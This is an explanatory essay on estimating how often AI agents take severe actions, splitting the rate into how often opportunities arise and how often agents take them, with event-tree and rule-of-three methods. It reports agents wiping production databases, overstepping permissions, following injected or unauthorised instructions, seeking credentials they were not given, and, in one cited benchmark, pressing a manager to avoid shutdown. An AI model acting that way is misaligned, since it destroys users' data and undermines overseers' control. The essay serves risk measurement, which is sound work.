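# Estimating how often AI agents take severe actions: how often the chance arises, and how often they take it

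## Why the incident rate is split into two factors

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services or sending messages to other agents. This is the working definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Companies give agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug, answering a customer or moving records. An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same way in *AGENT-RISK*, for one recorded run.

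Most episodes end with nothing worse than a poor result. In a few, the agent takes a severe action, meaning an unauthorised action that is seriously harmful or hard to undo. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes another agent, with access to a production server, that reportedly erased the finished season of a television show. Such reports show that severe actions happen, but we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many other agents had the same access and left the data alone.

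The incident rate is the share of all deployed episodes in which the agent takes the severe action. A developer needs this rate to decide whether to release an agent, and a company needs it to decide whether to give one access to its live systems.

### Counting rare incidents directly

Running the agent many times on ordinary work and counting the incidents works for common failures but is impractical for very rare ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that an event with probability μ on each run happens on average once every 1/μ ordinary runs. If μ is a few in a million, nearly every evaluation will have too few runs to record a single incident.

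A count of zero still carries some information, and the rule of three is the usual way to express it. Suppose each episode independently has probability r of an incident. The probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

r ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small.

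If n trials produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Three hundred episodes without a severe action are still consistent with a rate of 1 in 100. The upper limit should not be used as an estimate of the rate. Regulators' guidance on drug safety relies on the rule, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make side effects that never appeared in a trial look more frequent than they are.

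The same equation also gives a test budget. An evaluator needs about 3/r episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident when the true rate is r. As an example of cost, *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a study of coding agents, capped each episode at 80 steps and $1.50.

| True incident rate | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one | Cost at $1.50 an episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $450 |
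| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $45,000 |
| 7.5 in a million | 400,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $45 million |

For comparison, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, each a pass over a whole benchmark. Measuring a rate also takes many more episodes than seeing one incident. Estimating a rate of 7.5 in a million with a standard error of 20% of the rate takes about 25 incidents, which means running 3.3 million episodes at a cost of some $5 million.

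Rates this small matter because deployed models handle so many queries. A model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces about one harmful output a day on average, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). In the same paper's experiments, trying each request once missed most of the requests that could draw a harmful answer. Given 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on one try, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 tries each. For even rarer events, billions of samples might contain no failure, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*.

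Counting incidents in deployment requires no extra test episodes, but it detects harm only after it has happened, and it can't be done for an unreleased model. Replaying recorded traffic through the new model avoids the harm but is still likely to miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million replayed ones.

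### The formula

A severe action is often rare mainly because the agent seldom has the chance to take it. For example, an agent correcting a spelling mistake on a laptop with no connection to the live database cannot delete that database. An opportunity is a situation within an episode in which the agent could take the specified severe action, according to a definition written in advance.

Let A be the event that the agent takes the severe action in an episode, and O the event that the episode contains at least one opportunity. Every incident falls in an episode with an opportunity or in one without:

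P(A) = P(A and O) + P(A and not O)

If the action is impossible without an opportunity, the last term is zero. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A | O) = P(A and O) / P(O), and so P(A and O) = P(O) × P(A | O). Therefore

incident rate = q × p

The opportunity frequency, q, is the share of deployed episodes that contain at least one opportunity. The conditional propensity, p, is the share of those episodes in which the agent takes the severe action. The expected number of incidents over N episodes is N × q × p. This formula does not require the opportunity and the action to be statistically independent, because p is defined only over episodes that contain an opportunity.

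In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled whether agents had the opportunity to take an unauthorised action. Five models worked through 1,200 simulated runs of routine jobs such as sorting a mailbox or migrating a dataset. In half of the runs, the environment at some point offered a tool that the agent could use but had no authority to use. Agents took unauthorised actions in 32.2% of those 600 runs. They took none in the other 600, but the simulator made that impossible, so the zero is not evidence about how agents behave. The experiment does illustrate how the two factors combine. The chance of an opportunity (q) was 0.5, the chance that an agent took it (p) was 0.322, and the rate over all 1,200 runs was their product, about 16%.

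### A running example

In an invented but realistic case, a company's coding agent runs 10 million episodes a month. The severe action is destroying production data (the live records the company's services depend on) without authorisation. Reviewers read a random sample of 40,000 episodes and find 12 in which the agent had a chance to do this, so q = 12/40,000 = 0.0003. Separately, testers run the agent 200 times in situations designed to give it that chance. It destroys the data 5 times, so p = 5/200 = 2.5%.

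0.0003 × 0.025 = 0.0000075, or 7.5 incidents per million episodes

10,000,000 × 0.0000075 = 75 incidents a month

The reviewers' sample could not have produced the estimate of 7.5 in a million by itself. At that rate, 40,000 episodes contain 0.3 incidents on average and have roughly a three-in-four chance of containing none. If they contained none, the rule of three would give a ceiling of 75 in a million, or 750 incidents a month, which is ten times the estimate. The reviewers would need about 400,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one incident. The split needed 40,000 episodes that the company already had on file, the labour of reading them, and 200 tests at $1.50 each, for a total of $300.

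### What the split buys

Splitting the rate helps because each factor can be measured where it is common enough to measure. Deployment records are plentiful. In a study of how users direct its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. If q were 0.0003 in those sessions, they would contain about 120 opportunities. Dangerous opportunities seem to be a small part of real work. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic judged 0.8% of actions irreversible, though this figure counts single actions instead of episodes and includes ordinary ones such as emailing a customer.

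In tests that supply the chance, by contrast, agents can act often enough for a few hundred trials to suffice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for server administration and recorded whether they went ahead. They went ahead in 64.0% of runs where the operation was broad or irreversible and in 65.5% of other runs. Going ahead on a vague instruction is a looser criterion than taking a severe action, and p for destroying data will usually be much lower. But even if p is 2.5%, the first incident is expected after 40 of these tests, compared with about 133,000 random episodes.

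Each factor also has its own remedy. A company can lower q by removing opportunities for the severe action. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development databases from its production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data. If such a separation removed nine in ten opportunities in the running example, the expected count would drop from 75 a month to 7.5 with no change to the agent.

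A company can lower p by changing the agent or the information it works from. In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues gave agents shortened summaries of their earlier work that left out the rules on what they were allowed to do. When an opportunity was present, 62% of 250 runs ended in an unauthorised action. The researchers then restored the rules, kept the tasks and dangerous tools the same, and saw no unauthorised actions in another 250 runs. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a rate of about 1.2%. In their first experiment, agents that could see the full rules still took an unauthorised action in 9.33% of the runs that offered an opportunity. Reminding an agent of its limits helps a great deal, but a company that can also remove the opportunity has reason to do both.

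Splitting the rate also saves work, because the two factors change at different times. A new model can change p, while a new permission or a new kind of customer changes q. A developer that estimates them separately can rerun 200 tests for each new model and take a new deployment sample only when the agent's work changes.

### What it costs

The two sources must use the same definition of an opportunity. Suppose the reviewers in the running example count every episode in which the agent held the password to the production database, while the testers build only situations in which the agent holds the password and a failed update makes deletion look like the quickest fix. Then p applies only to a narrow, tempting subset of the situations that q counts. If only 3 of the reviewers' 12 episodes fit the testers' description, those situations account for about 19 incidents a month. Multiplying q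 by p would still give 75, even though the tests don't support any figure for the other nine episodes.

A definition can also be too narrow. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted hazards such as misleading messages in the simulated apps that agents were using, and recorded whether each planted text reached the agent. They also checked every run, including those with nothing planted, for attempts to change an app that the task did not require. The agents could reach every app, so such an attempt needed no planted message to prompt it. If an estimator counts only planted messages as opportunities, any unprompted violation falls outside q × p. The second term of the derivation is then no longer zero, and the full formula is

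incident rate = q × p + (1 − q) × p₀

where p₀ is the share of episodes without a recognised opportunity in which the agent takes the severe action all the same. Because q is tiny, 1 − q is almost 1, and p₀ enters at nearly full weight. In the running example a p₀ of only 7.5 in a million would double the incident rate, and 200 tests of recognised opportunities would give no hint of it.

Errors in the two factors also multiply. If q is too high by a factor of two and p by a factor of three, the product is too high by a factor of six, and the company prepares for 75 incidents a month when it should expect about 12. Multiplying two 95% upper limits compounds their caution in the same way, giving a ceiling more pessimistic than 95%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this problem for the rule of three. Two accurate averages can also give a wrong product when the common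 opportunities differ from the ones in which the agent misbehaves.

The split is still necessary even with other methods for estimating rare events. Yang and colleagues alter a model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered version and correct the result mathematically. In tests on two small models, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities below one in 10 million. The method could help when p is too small for ordinary tests. But because it holds the input fixed, it cannot measure how often the work of a company's customers gives the agent access to a production database.

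When incidents are frequent enough, an evaluator should count them directly, because this doesn't require defining an opportunity and has only one source of error. Splitting the rate is worth the extra complication when 3/r is more episodes than anyone can run, or when a decision has to be made before deployment, and both are usually true for the most severe actions.

### The order of the steps

The estimator first traces the chain of events from an instruction to the severe action, to determine where the opportunity ends and the agent's own conduct begins. They then define an opportunity in writing before counting any. Next, they measure how often opportunities arise (q) in deployment records and how often the agent takes them (p) in tests, reweighting the test results so that each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs in real work. Before multiplying q by p, they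 check whether averaging has hidden a link between how common a situation is and how the agent behaves in it. They then give the product an uncertainty range and, where records allow, compare it with replayed traffic. The estimate can then be applied to real incidents, the effects of safety training, and forecasts for agents with wider permissions.

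## Laying out the chain of events, as nuclear and aviation safety do

An event tree is a diagram of the ways one starting event can play out, with a probability on every branch. Safety engineers draw event trees for accidents that are too rare to count. The first large-scale use of the method was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated how often US nuclear power plants might have a catastrophic accident. One of its appendices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), explains that the study used event trees because plants had not yet run long enough for anyone to work out the rate from accident records.

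A tree begins with an initiating event and its frequency. In the appendix's main example, the event is a pipe break in the reactor's cooling system. The analyst then lists the safety functions that should respond: shutting down the reactor, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat from the building, and keeping the building sealed. At each function the tree splits into two branches, one for success and one for failure. Five functions therefore give 2^5 = 32 paths, each a possible accident.

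Each branch has a conditional probability, the chance of that outcome given what has already happened on the path. The analyst multiplies the initiating frequency by the probabilities along each path to get that path's frequency, then adds up the frequencies of the paths that end badly. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling first injects water and later recirculates it, and the core melts if either phase fails. Injection fails 1% of the time, and recirculation fails 2% of the time when injection has worked.

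injection fails: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000100

injection works, recirculation fails: 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0000198

core melts: 0.0000298 per reactor-year, or about once in 34,000 reactor-years

This tree has no branch for recirculation after injection has failed, because by then the core will melt anyway. The commission's analysts cut one version of their tree from 32 paths to 12 by removing branches that made no physical difference.

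### The tree for the running example

In the running example, the starting event is an episode. To destroy production data, the agent must have access to the production database, and its work must lead to an ambiguous clean-up, such as when a failed update leaves tables that could be either leftovers or live records. The agent must then issue a command that deletes those tables. Finally, the company's safeguard, a filter meant to block deletions in production, must fail to stop the command.

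| Branch | Probability, given the branches above it | Episodes a month |
|---|---|---|
| An episode begins | | 10,000,000 |
| The agent has production access | 6% | 600,000 |
| An ambiguous clean-up arises | 0.5% | 3,000 |
| The agent issues the deleting command | 2.5% | 75 |
| The filter fails to stop it | 20% | 15 |

The opportunity frequency, q, combines access and the ambiguous clean-up: q = 0.06 × 0.005 = 0.0003. The conditional propensity, p, is how often the agent chooses to delete when it has that opportunity. The filter is applied after the agent acts, so it belongs to neither factor. Of the 75 severe actions, 15 get past the filter and end in lost data. The company needs the figure of 15 to judge its losses, but 75 is the better measure of the agent, because all 75 commands would do harm at a company without the filter.

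An estimator has to decide which step of the estimate includes each safeguard, and count it only there. Suppose the testers leave the filter on and record only the deletions that get past it. They would see about 1 deletion in 200 tests instead of 5 deletions, so their p would be 0.5%. Multiplying again by the 20% of deletions that get past the filter would give 3 losses a month instead of 15.

The order of the branches matters too, because each probability applies only to the episodes that reach it. If the 0.5% were measured over all episodes instead of those with production access, there would be 50,000 ambiguous clean-ups a month. If 6% of them involved production access, there would be 3,000 opportunities, as before. But agents that do database maintenance are likely to have production access more often and to do more of these clean-ups. If 30% of the clean-ups involved production access,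 there would be 15,000 opportunities, five times the estimate of 3,000.

Splitting q into two branches can also reduce the work of measuring it. A company can usually tell from its permission records which episodes had production access, so its reviewers could read only those. In a random sample of 40,000 episodes, about 2,400 would have access, and all 12 opportunities would be among them.

### Errors per opportunity and collisions per encounter

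Human reliability analysis, the study of how often people make mistakes when they run complex equipment, has a close equivalent of p in the human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. The field's standard reference is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final version 1983). If technicians close 2,000 valves in a year and close the wrong one 4 times, the error probability is 4/2,000, or 0.2%. The denominator is usually the hard part to determine. A plant has reason to record mistakes but may not count the valves that staff closed correctly, so the analyst has to estimate how often staff handled each valve. People who test an AI agent avoid this problem because they know how many opportunities they supplied, but anyone working from deployment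 records still has to find the opportunities that the agent passed up.

Studies of aircraft collision avoidance use both factors. A collision-avoidance system warns pilots when another aircraft is on a converging path and tells them to climb or descend. Near collisions are too rare to count, so engineers use radar recordings to measure how often aircraft come close enough for the system to matter, which they call an encounter. From the same recordings they build a statistical model of how the two aircraft move, and they use it to generate large numbers of simulated encounters. They run the system in each one and record how often the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built encounter models of this kind from US radar data. The final calculation has the same form as q ×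 p:

near collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × chance of a near collision in an encounter

If aircraft had 1 encounter per 100 flight hours, and 1 in 1,000 simulated encounters ended in a near collision, the near-collision rate would be 1 per 100,000 flight hours. As with q and p, the simulated encounters must match the recorded ones.

Engineers often simulate the same encounters with and without the system and report the ratio of the two collision probabilities. The encounter rate cancels out, so an error in it doesn't affect the ratio. An evaluator can compare two versions of an agent the same way. If the new version deletes data in 1% of the test situations and the old one in 2.5%, the new version's incident rate should be 60% lower whatever the value of q, provided that the tests represent the real opportunities and both versions encounter the same number of those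 opportunities.

### How far to trust the total

The Reactor Safety Study drew heavy criticism, much of it for sounding too certain. Its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data supported, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the agency's historian. In 1977 the commission set up an outside group to review the work, and the group reported its findings in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). The group judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because of thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with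 a common cause. It added that no tree can ever be complete, so analysts have to show that whatever they left out is small.

Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, then sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the figure for overall risk as reliable. Commission staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or requirements, if they took the criticisms into account.

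*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, however, set the group's report beside earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund. It argued that the study's results could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and were more likely to be quite pessimistic.

Two months after the policy statement, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The tree had been useful for finding the important paths, although its total was unreliable. Similarly, a company estimating its agent's incident rate should trust a finding that most of the risk comes from ambiguous clean-ups more than the figure of 15 losses a month.

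### Common causes

In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several parts of a system at once. Suppose two backup pumps each fail 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from losing a shared power supply, they will fail together at least once in 1,000 demands, which is ten times as often.

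An event tree can represent this because its probabilities are conditional, so the events need not be independent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave electric power its own branch because almost all the emergency systems needed it. Other dependencies were harder to see. In one type of reactor, three of the systems that pumped water drew on the same storage tank, and analysts discovered this only when they combined the detailed diagrams of how each system could fail.

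In the running example, a wrong label could be a common cause, because it makes the agent think that deletion is safe and also makes the filter let the command through. Suppose the filter's 20% failure rate comes from trials on correctly labelled databases, but 30 of the agent's 75 commands each month are aimed at production databases mislabelled as test copies. The filter then lets through all 30 of those commands and 20% of the other 45, or 9, so the company loses data 39 times a month instead of the estimated 15. The estimator can avoid this error by making the label the first branch of the tree and measuring the later probabilities separately for right and wrong labels.

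Common causes can also link separate episodes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes cyber risks as highly interdependent, because an attack can spread across connected systems. If hundreds of agents read the same wrong label, they could make a year's worth of deletions in an afternoon. The long-run average might still be 15 losses a month, even if most months had none and a few had a great many.

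### Carrying the method to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment means estimating risk by tracing chains of events and assigning them probabilities. Several groups have begun to adapt it to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often a chain of events starts by the probability that it runs to the end and the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, they split the starting frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. To use invented figures, if 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, each attempt has a 6% chance of success and each success causes $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $6 million a year.

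Incident data is scarce, so most of the inputs are expert judgements. Each expert gives a best guess with a lower and an upper bound, discusses these with the others and then revises them. A computer draws a value for each input from the resulting ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). In seven, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

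The models assume independence in some places but not in others. Within a path, each step's probability is conditional on the success of the steps before it. Where an attacker has several alternative routes, the basic formula treats them as independent:

chance that at least one route works = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If both depend on the same weakness and always succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%. A shared cause therefore lowers the risk when either route is enough, but raises it when two safeguards must both fail. Murray and colleagues handle known shared causes by adding them to the model, as the nuclear analysts did with electric power. They expect more people to attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed, but they leave this link out of the model. They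 also set to zero the term that would normally account for routes nobody has thought of.

Unforeseen routes to failure may be a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that classical risk assessment expects analysts to identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. They consider this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says the method needs substantial changes because AI systems can adapt to new contexts and it is hard to see how they work.

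### Where an agent differs from a pump

Nuclear analysts adapted event trees from the decision trees that business analysts used. They changed the name because a reactor's safety systems are largely automatic and an accident involves few decisions. An AI agent's chain of events has a decision in the middle, which weakens the comparison with a reactor in two ways.

One is that the agent's choice can depend on what it expects to happen next. An agent that knows about the filter might issue doubtful commands more readily, expecting the filter to catch any mistake, whereas a pump does not become less reliable when engineers install a second one behind it. If p doubled to 5% for this reason, the company would have 150 deleting commands a month and 30 losses. That is fewer than the 75 losses with no filter and the original p, but twice as many as the tree predicted. Testers can check for this by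 running the same situations with and without a mention of the filter in the agent's instructions.

The other difference is that a pump cannot cause the pipe break it responds to, whereas an agent may create its own opportunities, for instance by searching for a password that nobody gave it. The share of episodes with production access, 6% here, would then depend on the agent as well as the company's permissions. A new model could raise q as well as p, and comparing two models on the same tests would not measure the change in q.

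These differences make the total less certain, but the tree still shows the assumptions behind it. A company given only the total, 15 losses a month, can't check it. If the company also has the tree, its database team might object that the filter misses 40% of deletions rather than 20%, and anyone could then recalculate the total as 30. Murray and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind of review. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. One reviewer is little evidence, but the trial was possible only because the estimate was broken into separate probabilities.

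An alternative is to ask experts for the overall risk directly. Experts can allow for things that a fixed tree leaves out, such as attackers who try harder once an attack becomes profitable, and a single calculation may hide their disagreement about its structure. These concerns are serious when every branch is itself an expert's guess, and asking for the overall figure as well would be a sensible check. They matter less for an agent already in use. In the running example, the company can take the first two probabilities from its records and the other two from tests, so if people disagree about a branch, they can read more episodes or run more tests.

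## Deciding what counts as an opportunity

In the running example, an opportunity is an episode with both production access and an ambiguous clean-up. A company could define it differently, for example by counting every episode with production access, or only those in which the agent considered deleting something. The choice can change q by a factor of hundreds, but it doesn't affect how much data the agent destroys, so p has to change by about the same factor in the other direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses "opportunity" in another sense, which concerns whether a harmful attempt could get past a company's safeguards.

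### Four definitions, from loose to strict

The loosest definition counts an episode as an opportunity whenever the agent has working access to the production database. A program can apply this definition by matching each episode to the company's records of which credentials the agent held. It should record what the system would let the agent do, which may differ from what the company allows. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call an AI system's means of affecting the world "affordances" and its authorisation to use them "permissions". They mention that OpenAI's agent Operator bought something after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Operator had the affordance but lacked the permission, which is true of every severe action.

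A stricter definition adds a reason or pressure to act, such as the ambiguous tables in the running example. A reviewer can label this from the error messages and the state of the database before the agent responds. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar idea from the fraud triangle, a criminological model that explains fraud by a pressure, an opening and a rationalisation. Its simulated office agents come across a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and an opening, such as a colleague who could postpone it.

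A stricter definition also requires that the agent saw the relevant information. If the suspicious tables appear only in a listing that the agent never opened, the episode doesn't count as an opportunity. A program can check this by searching the text that the agent received before it acted.

The strictest definition requires the agent to have recognised the option. The only evidence of this in the log is the agent's written reasoning, so a coder looks there for any mention of deleting the tables. Zhang and colleagues had a language model answer a similar yes-or-no question for each run.

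The table applies all four definitions to the running example, with invented counts for the two strictest.

| An episode counts if the agent has | Opportunities a month | q | Deletions in them | p | Deletions in other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| production access | 600,000 | 6% | 75 | 0.0125% | 0 |
| also a reason to delete | 3,000 | 0.03% | 75 | 2.5% | 0 |
| also seen the tables | 2,000 | 0.02% | 70 | 3.5% | 5 |
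| also considered deleting them | 1,000 | 0.01% | 60 | 6% | 15 |

Each added condition can only lower q, and it usually raises p because it removes episodes in which the agent had little reason to delete anything.

### Using one definition for both factors

Suppose there are N episodes, M of them contain an opportunity, and the agent takes the severe action in K of those M. Then

q × p = (M/N) × (K/M) = K/N

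The number of opportunities cancels out when the two rates are multiplied, so any definition that includes all 75 deletions gives a rate of 75 in 10 million, however many harmless episodes it also includes.

M cancels only if it is the same number in both factors. It may not be if the company takes q from its access records (6%) and p from tests in which a failed update makes deletion tempting (2.5%).

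0.06 × 0.025 = 0.0015, or 15,000 deletions a month

That is 200 times too many, because only one in 200 episodes with production access also has an ambiguous clean-up. The mistake is easy to make because access is the quickest thing to count in the records, while testers build tempting situations, since they would observe little from an agent with no reason to delete anything. The reverse mistake, a q of 0.03% with a p of 0.0125%, gives about 0.4 deletions a month and is far more dangerous.

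A mismatch can also come from the rules the agent can see. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents whose memory contains withdrawn instructions, reports that agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where no rule opposed it and in 12.9% where a rule explicitly prohibited it. The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Among the prohibited actions, the rate ranged from zero for deleting logs to 46.1% for deleting backups, which the rule allowed with written approval. A definition should specify whether the agent can see a rule against the action and whether that rule has exceptions.

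### Severe actions outside the definition

A strict definition can leave some severe actions outside it, as the last column of the table shows. An agent might run a script that deletes every table with a certain kind of name, without having looked at the tables. The full formula counts these cases in its second term, the leakage, where p₀ is the rate without an opportunity:

incident rate = q × p + (1 − q) × p₀

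Under the strictest definition in the table, q × p is 6 in a million and leakage adds 1.5 in a million, for the same total of 7.5.

Leakage can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues ran ten models through 35 scenarios, then removed the threat, the opening or both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs with both, 34.5% with only the opening, 34.9% with only the threat and 0.3% with neither. The study also counted acts milder than a severe action as misbehaviour, such as pressing a manager to keep the agent running. Suppose that 1% of a company's episodes had both a threat and an opening, and 10% had only an opening. At Gemini's rates, episodes with both would add 0.62 percentage points to the overall rate of misbehaviour and those with only an opening would add 3.45, so a definition of opportunity that required both would miss most of the misbehaviour.

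Lia and Dipta report figures for every term of the formula. In what they call the authority hazard, someone other than the user asks the agent to change something the user has decided. For example, a friend emails to suggest a different password from the one the user chose. The message's text reached the agent in 74.2% of 32,989 runs. Agents made the requested change in 47.6% of the runs where they saw the message and 7.1% of the runs where they didn't.

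0.742 × 0.476 + 0.258 × 0.071 ≈ 0.37, or 37% of all runs

The same sum works for two of their other hazards:

| Hazard | Text reached the agent (q) | Violation if it did (p) | Violation if it did not (p₀) | All runs | Share due to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from someone without authority | 74.2% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 37% | 5% |
| Instruction hidden in a record | 53.4% | 20.4% | 0.2% | 11% | 1% |
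| Request that needs an app outside the task | 59.9% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 17% | 11% |

Leakage is lowest for hidden instructions because agents rarely do anything so specific by chance. The researchers planted a hazard in every run, and in most scenarios they also told the agent to read the user's messages, so the q column does not show how often hidden instructions occur in real work.

One drawback of requiring that the agent has seen the information is that q then depends on the model as well as on the work. In these data, Claude Fable 5.1 saw the authority message in 96% of runs, and the weaker Qwen3 235B saw it in only 55%. Among runs where they saw the message, Claude gave way in 37% and Qwen in 56%. Over all runs, the rates were similar, at 36% for Claude and 34% for Qwen, because Claude saw the message more often. A company that replaced Qwen with Claude, measured the new p and kept the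 old q would estimate a rate of 0.55 × 0.37 = 20%, little more than half the true 36%.

A search for what the agent has seen can also miss some of it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) reanalysed ActBench, a safety benchmark in which attack content reaches agents by several routes. They looked for the first message containing that content and compared how often the agent acted unsafely with and without it.

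| Where the attack content was | Located in the log | Unsafe if located | Unsafe if not located | Unsafe, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from outside services | 96.65% | 58.47% | 40.0% | 57.9% |
| Local files, memory and tool descriptions | 69.31% | 65.81% | 35.4% | 56.5% |

The rates over all runs are nearly equal, although local content looks more dangerous in the third column. The fourth column probably reflects a faulty search more than true leakage. Agents are unlikely to carry out an attack 35% to 40% of the time without encountering it, so many of them had presumably read content that the search missed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had required the search to succeed in at least 70% of runs for each route. Local content fell just short, and they drew no conclusion about which route was worse. An estimator who ignored the runs with no located content would miss 19% of the unsafe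 actions for local content but only 2% for outside services.

### Which definition to use

Requiring that the agent recognize the opportunity is the least practical choice. Testers can give an agent access, a reason and the relevant information, but they can't make it think of deletion. Written reasoning is also an unreliable record of what an agent has noticed. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of Zhang and colleagues' runs but showed full reasoning in only 30%. Full reasoning meant showing awareness of the threat and the opening, acknowledging that using the opening would be wrong, and giving a reason for what it did.

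If an opportunity is any episode in which the agent has access to the data, every deletion falls within an opportunity, because an agent without access cannot delete the data. But if p, the probability of deletion per opportunity, is 0.0125%, testers would need about 24,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. Requiring that the agent also have a reason to delete the data cuts that number to 120.

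For most purposes, the best compromise is to count an opportunity when the agent has both the access needed to take the severe action and a reason to take it. Reviewers and testers can both establish this from the agent's surroundings, and it depends less on which model is running. Whether the agent saw the relevant information and recognised the option can then help explain p, the probability that it takes the action when it has the opportunity.

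The remaining weakness is that an agent might delete data for no visible reason. For a model already in use, the company can search the month's other 597,000 episodes with production access. If it finds no deletions, the rule of three gives an upper limit on leakage of about 3 a month. An unreleased model has no such logs, so testers would need about 240,000 episodes without a deletion, costing about $360,000, to show that leakage would add less than a tenth to the 75 expected deletions. An estimate for a new model therefore often has to assume that its leakage is no higher than the old model's, and the company should state that assumption.

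### Units and repeated chances

The same behaviour can look twice as common when counted per agent as when counted per task. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) gave 200 agents the same 18 data-analysis tasks and recorded how often they probed, for example by opening files outside the task's folder. Probing occurred in 18% of tasks, but 36% of agents did it at least once.

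The unit for counting opportunities could be a tool call, a decision or an episode. Tool calls are easy to count but don't match actions one to one, because one deletion might take ten calls and one call might delete a hundred tables. A decision is closer to what p is meant to describe, but logs seldom show where one begins. An episode has a clear start and end, so it is usually the best unit. Both factors must use the same unit. If each of the 3,000 opportunities contained four decisions, multiplying 12,000 decisions by the 2.5% chance per episode would give 300 deletions a month instead of 75.

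Repeated chances also affect the tests. Suppose each test offers a single decision, and the agent deletes the data in 2.5% of them, while a real episode offers four. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one deletion in an episode would be

1 − 0.975⁴ = 9.6%, or about 290 deletions a month

If an agent that declined once always declined again, the chance would stay at 2.5%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so tests should offer about as many decisions as real episodes do. Only the first deletion counts. Jiang and Colditz used the same rule and stopped observing each task at the first act of probing.

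### Agreement between reviewers

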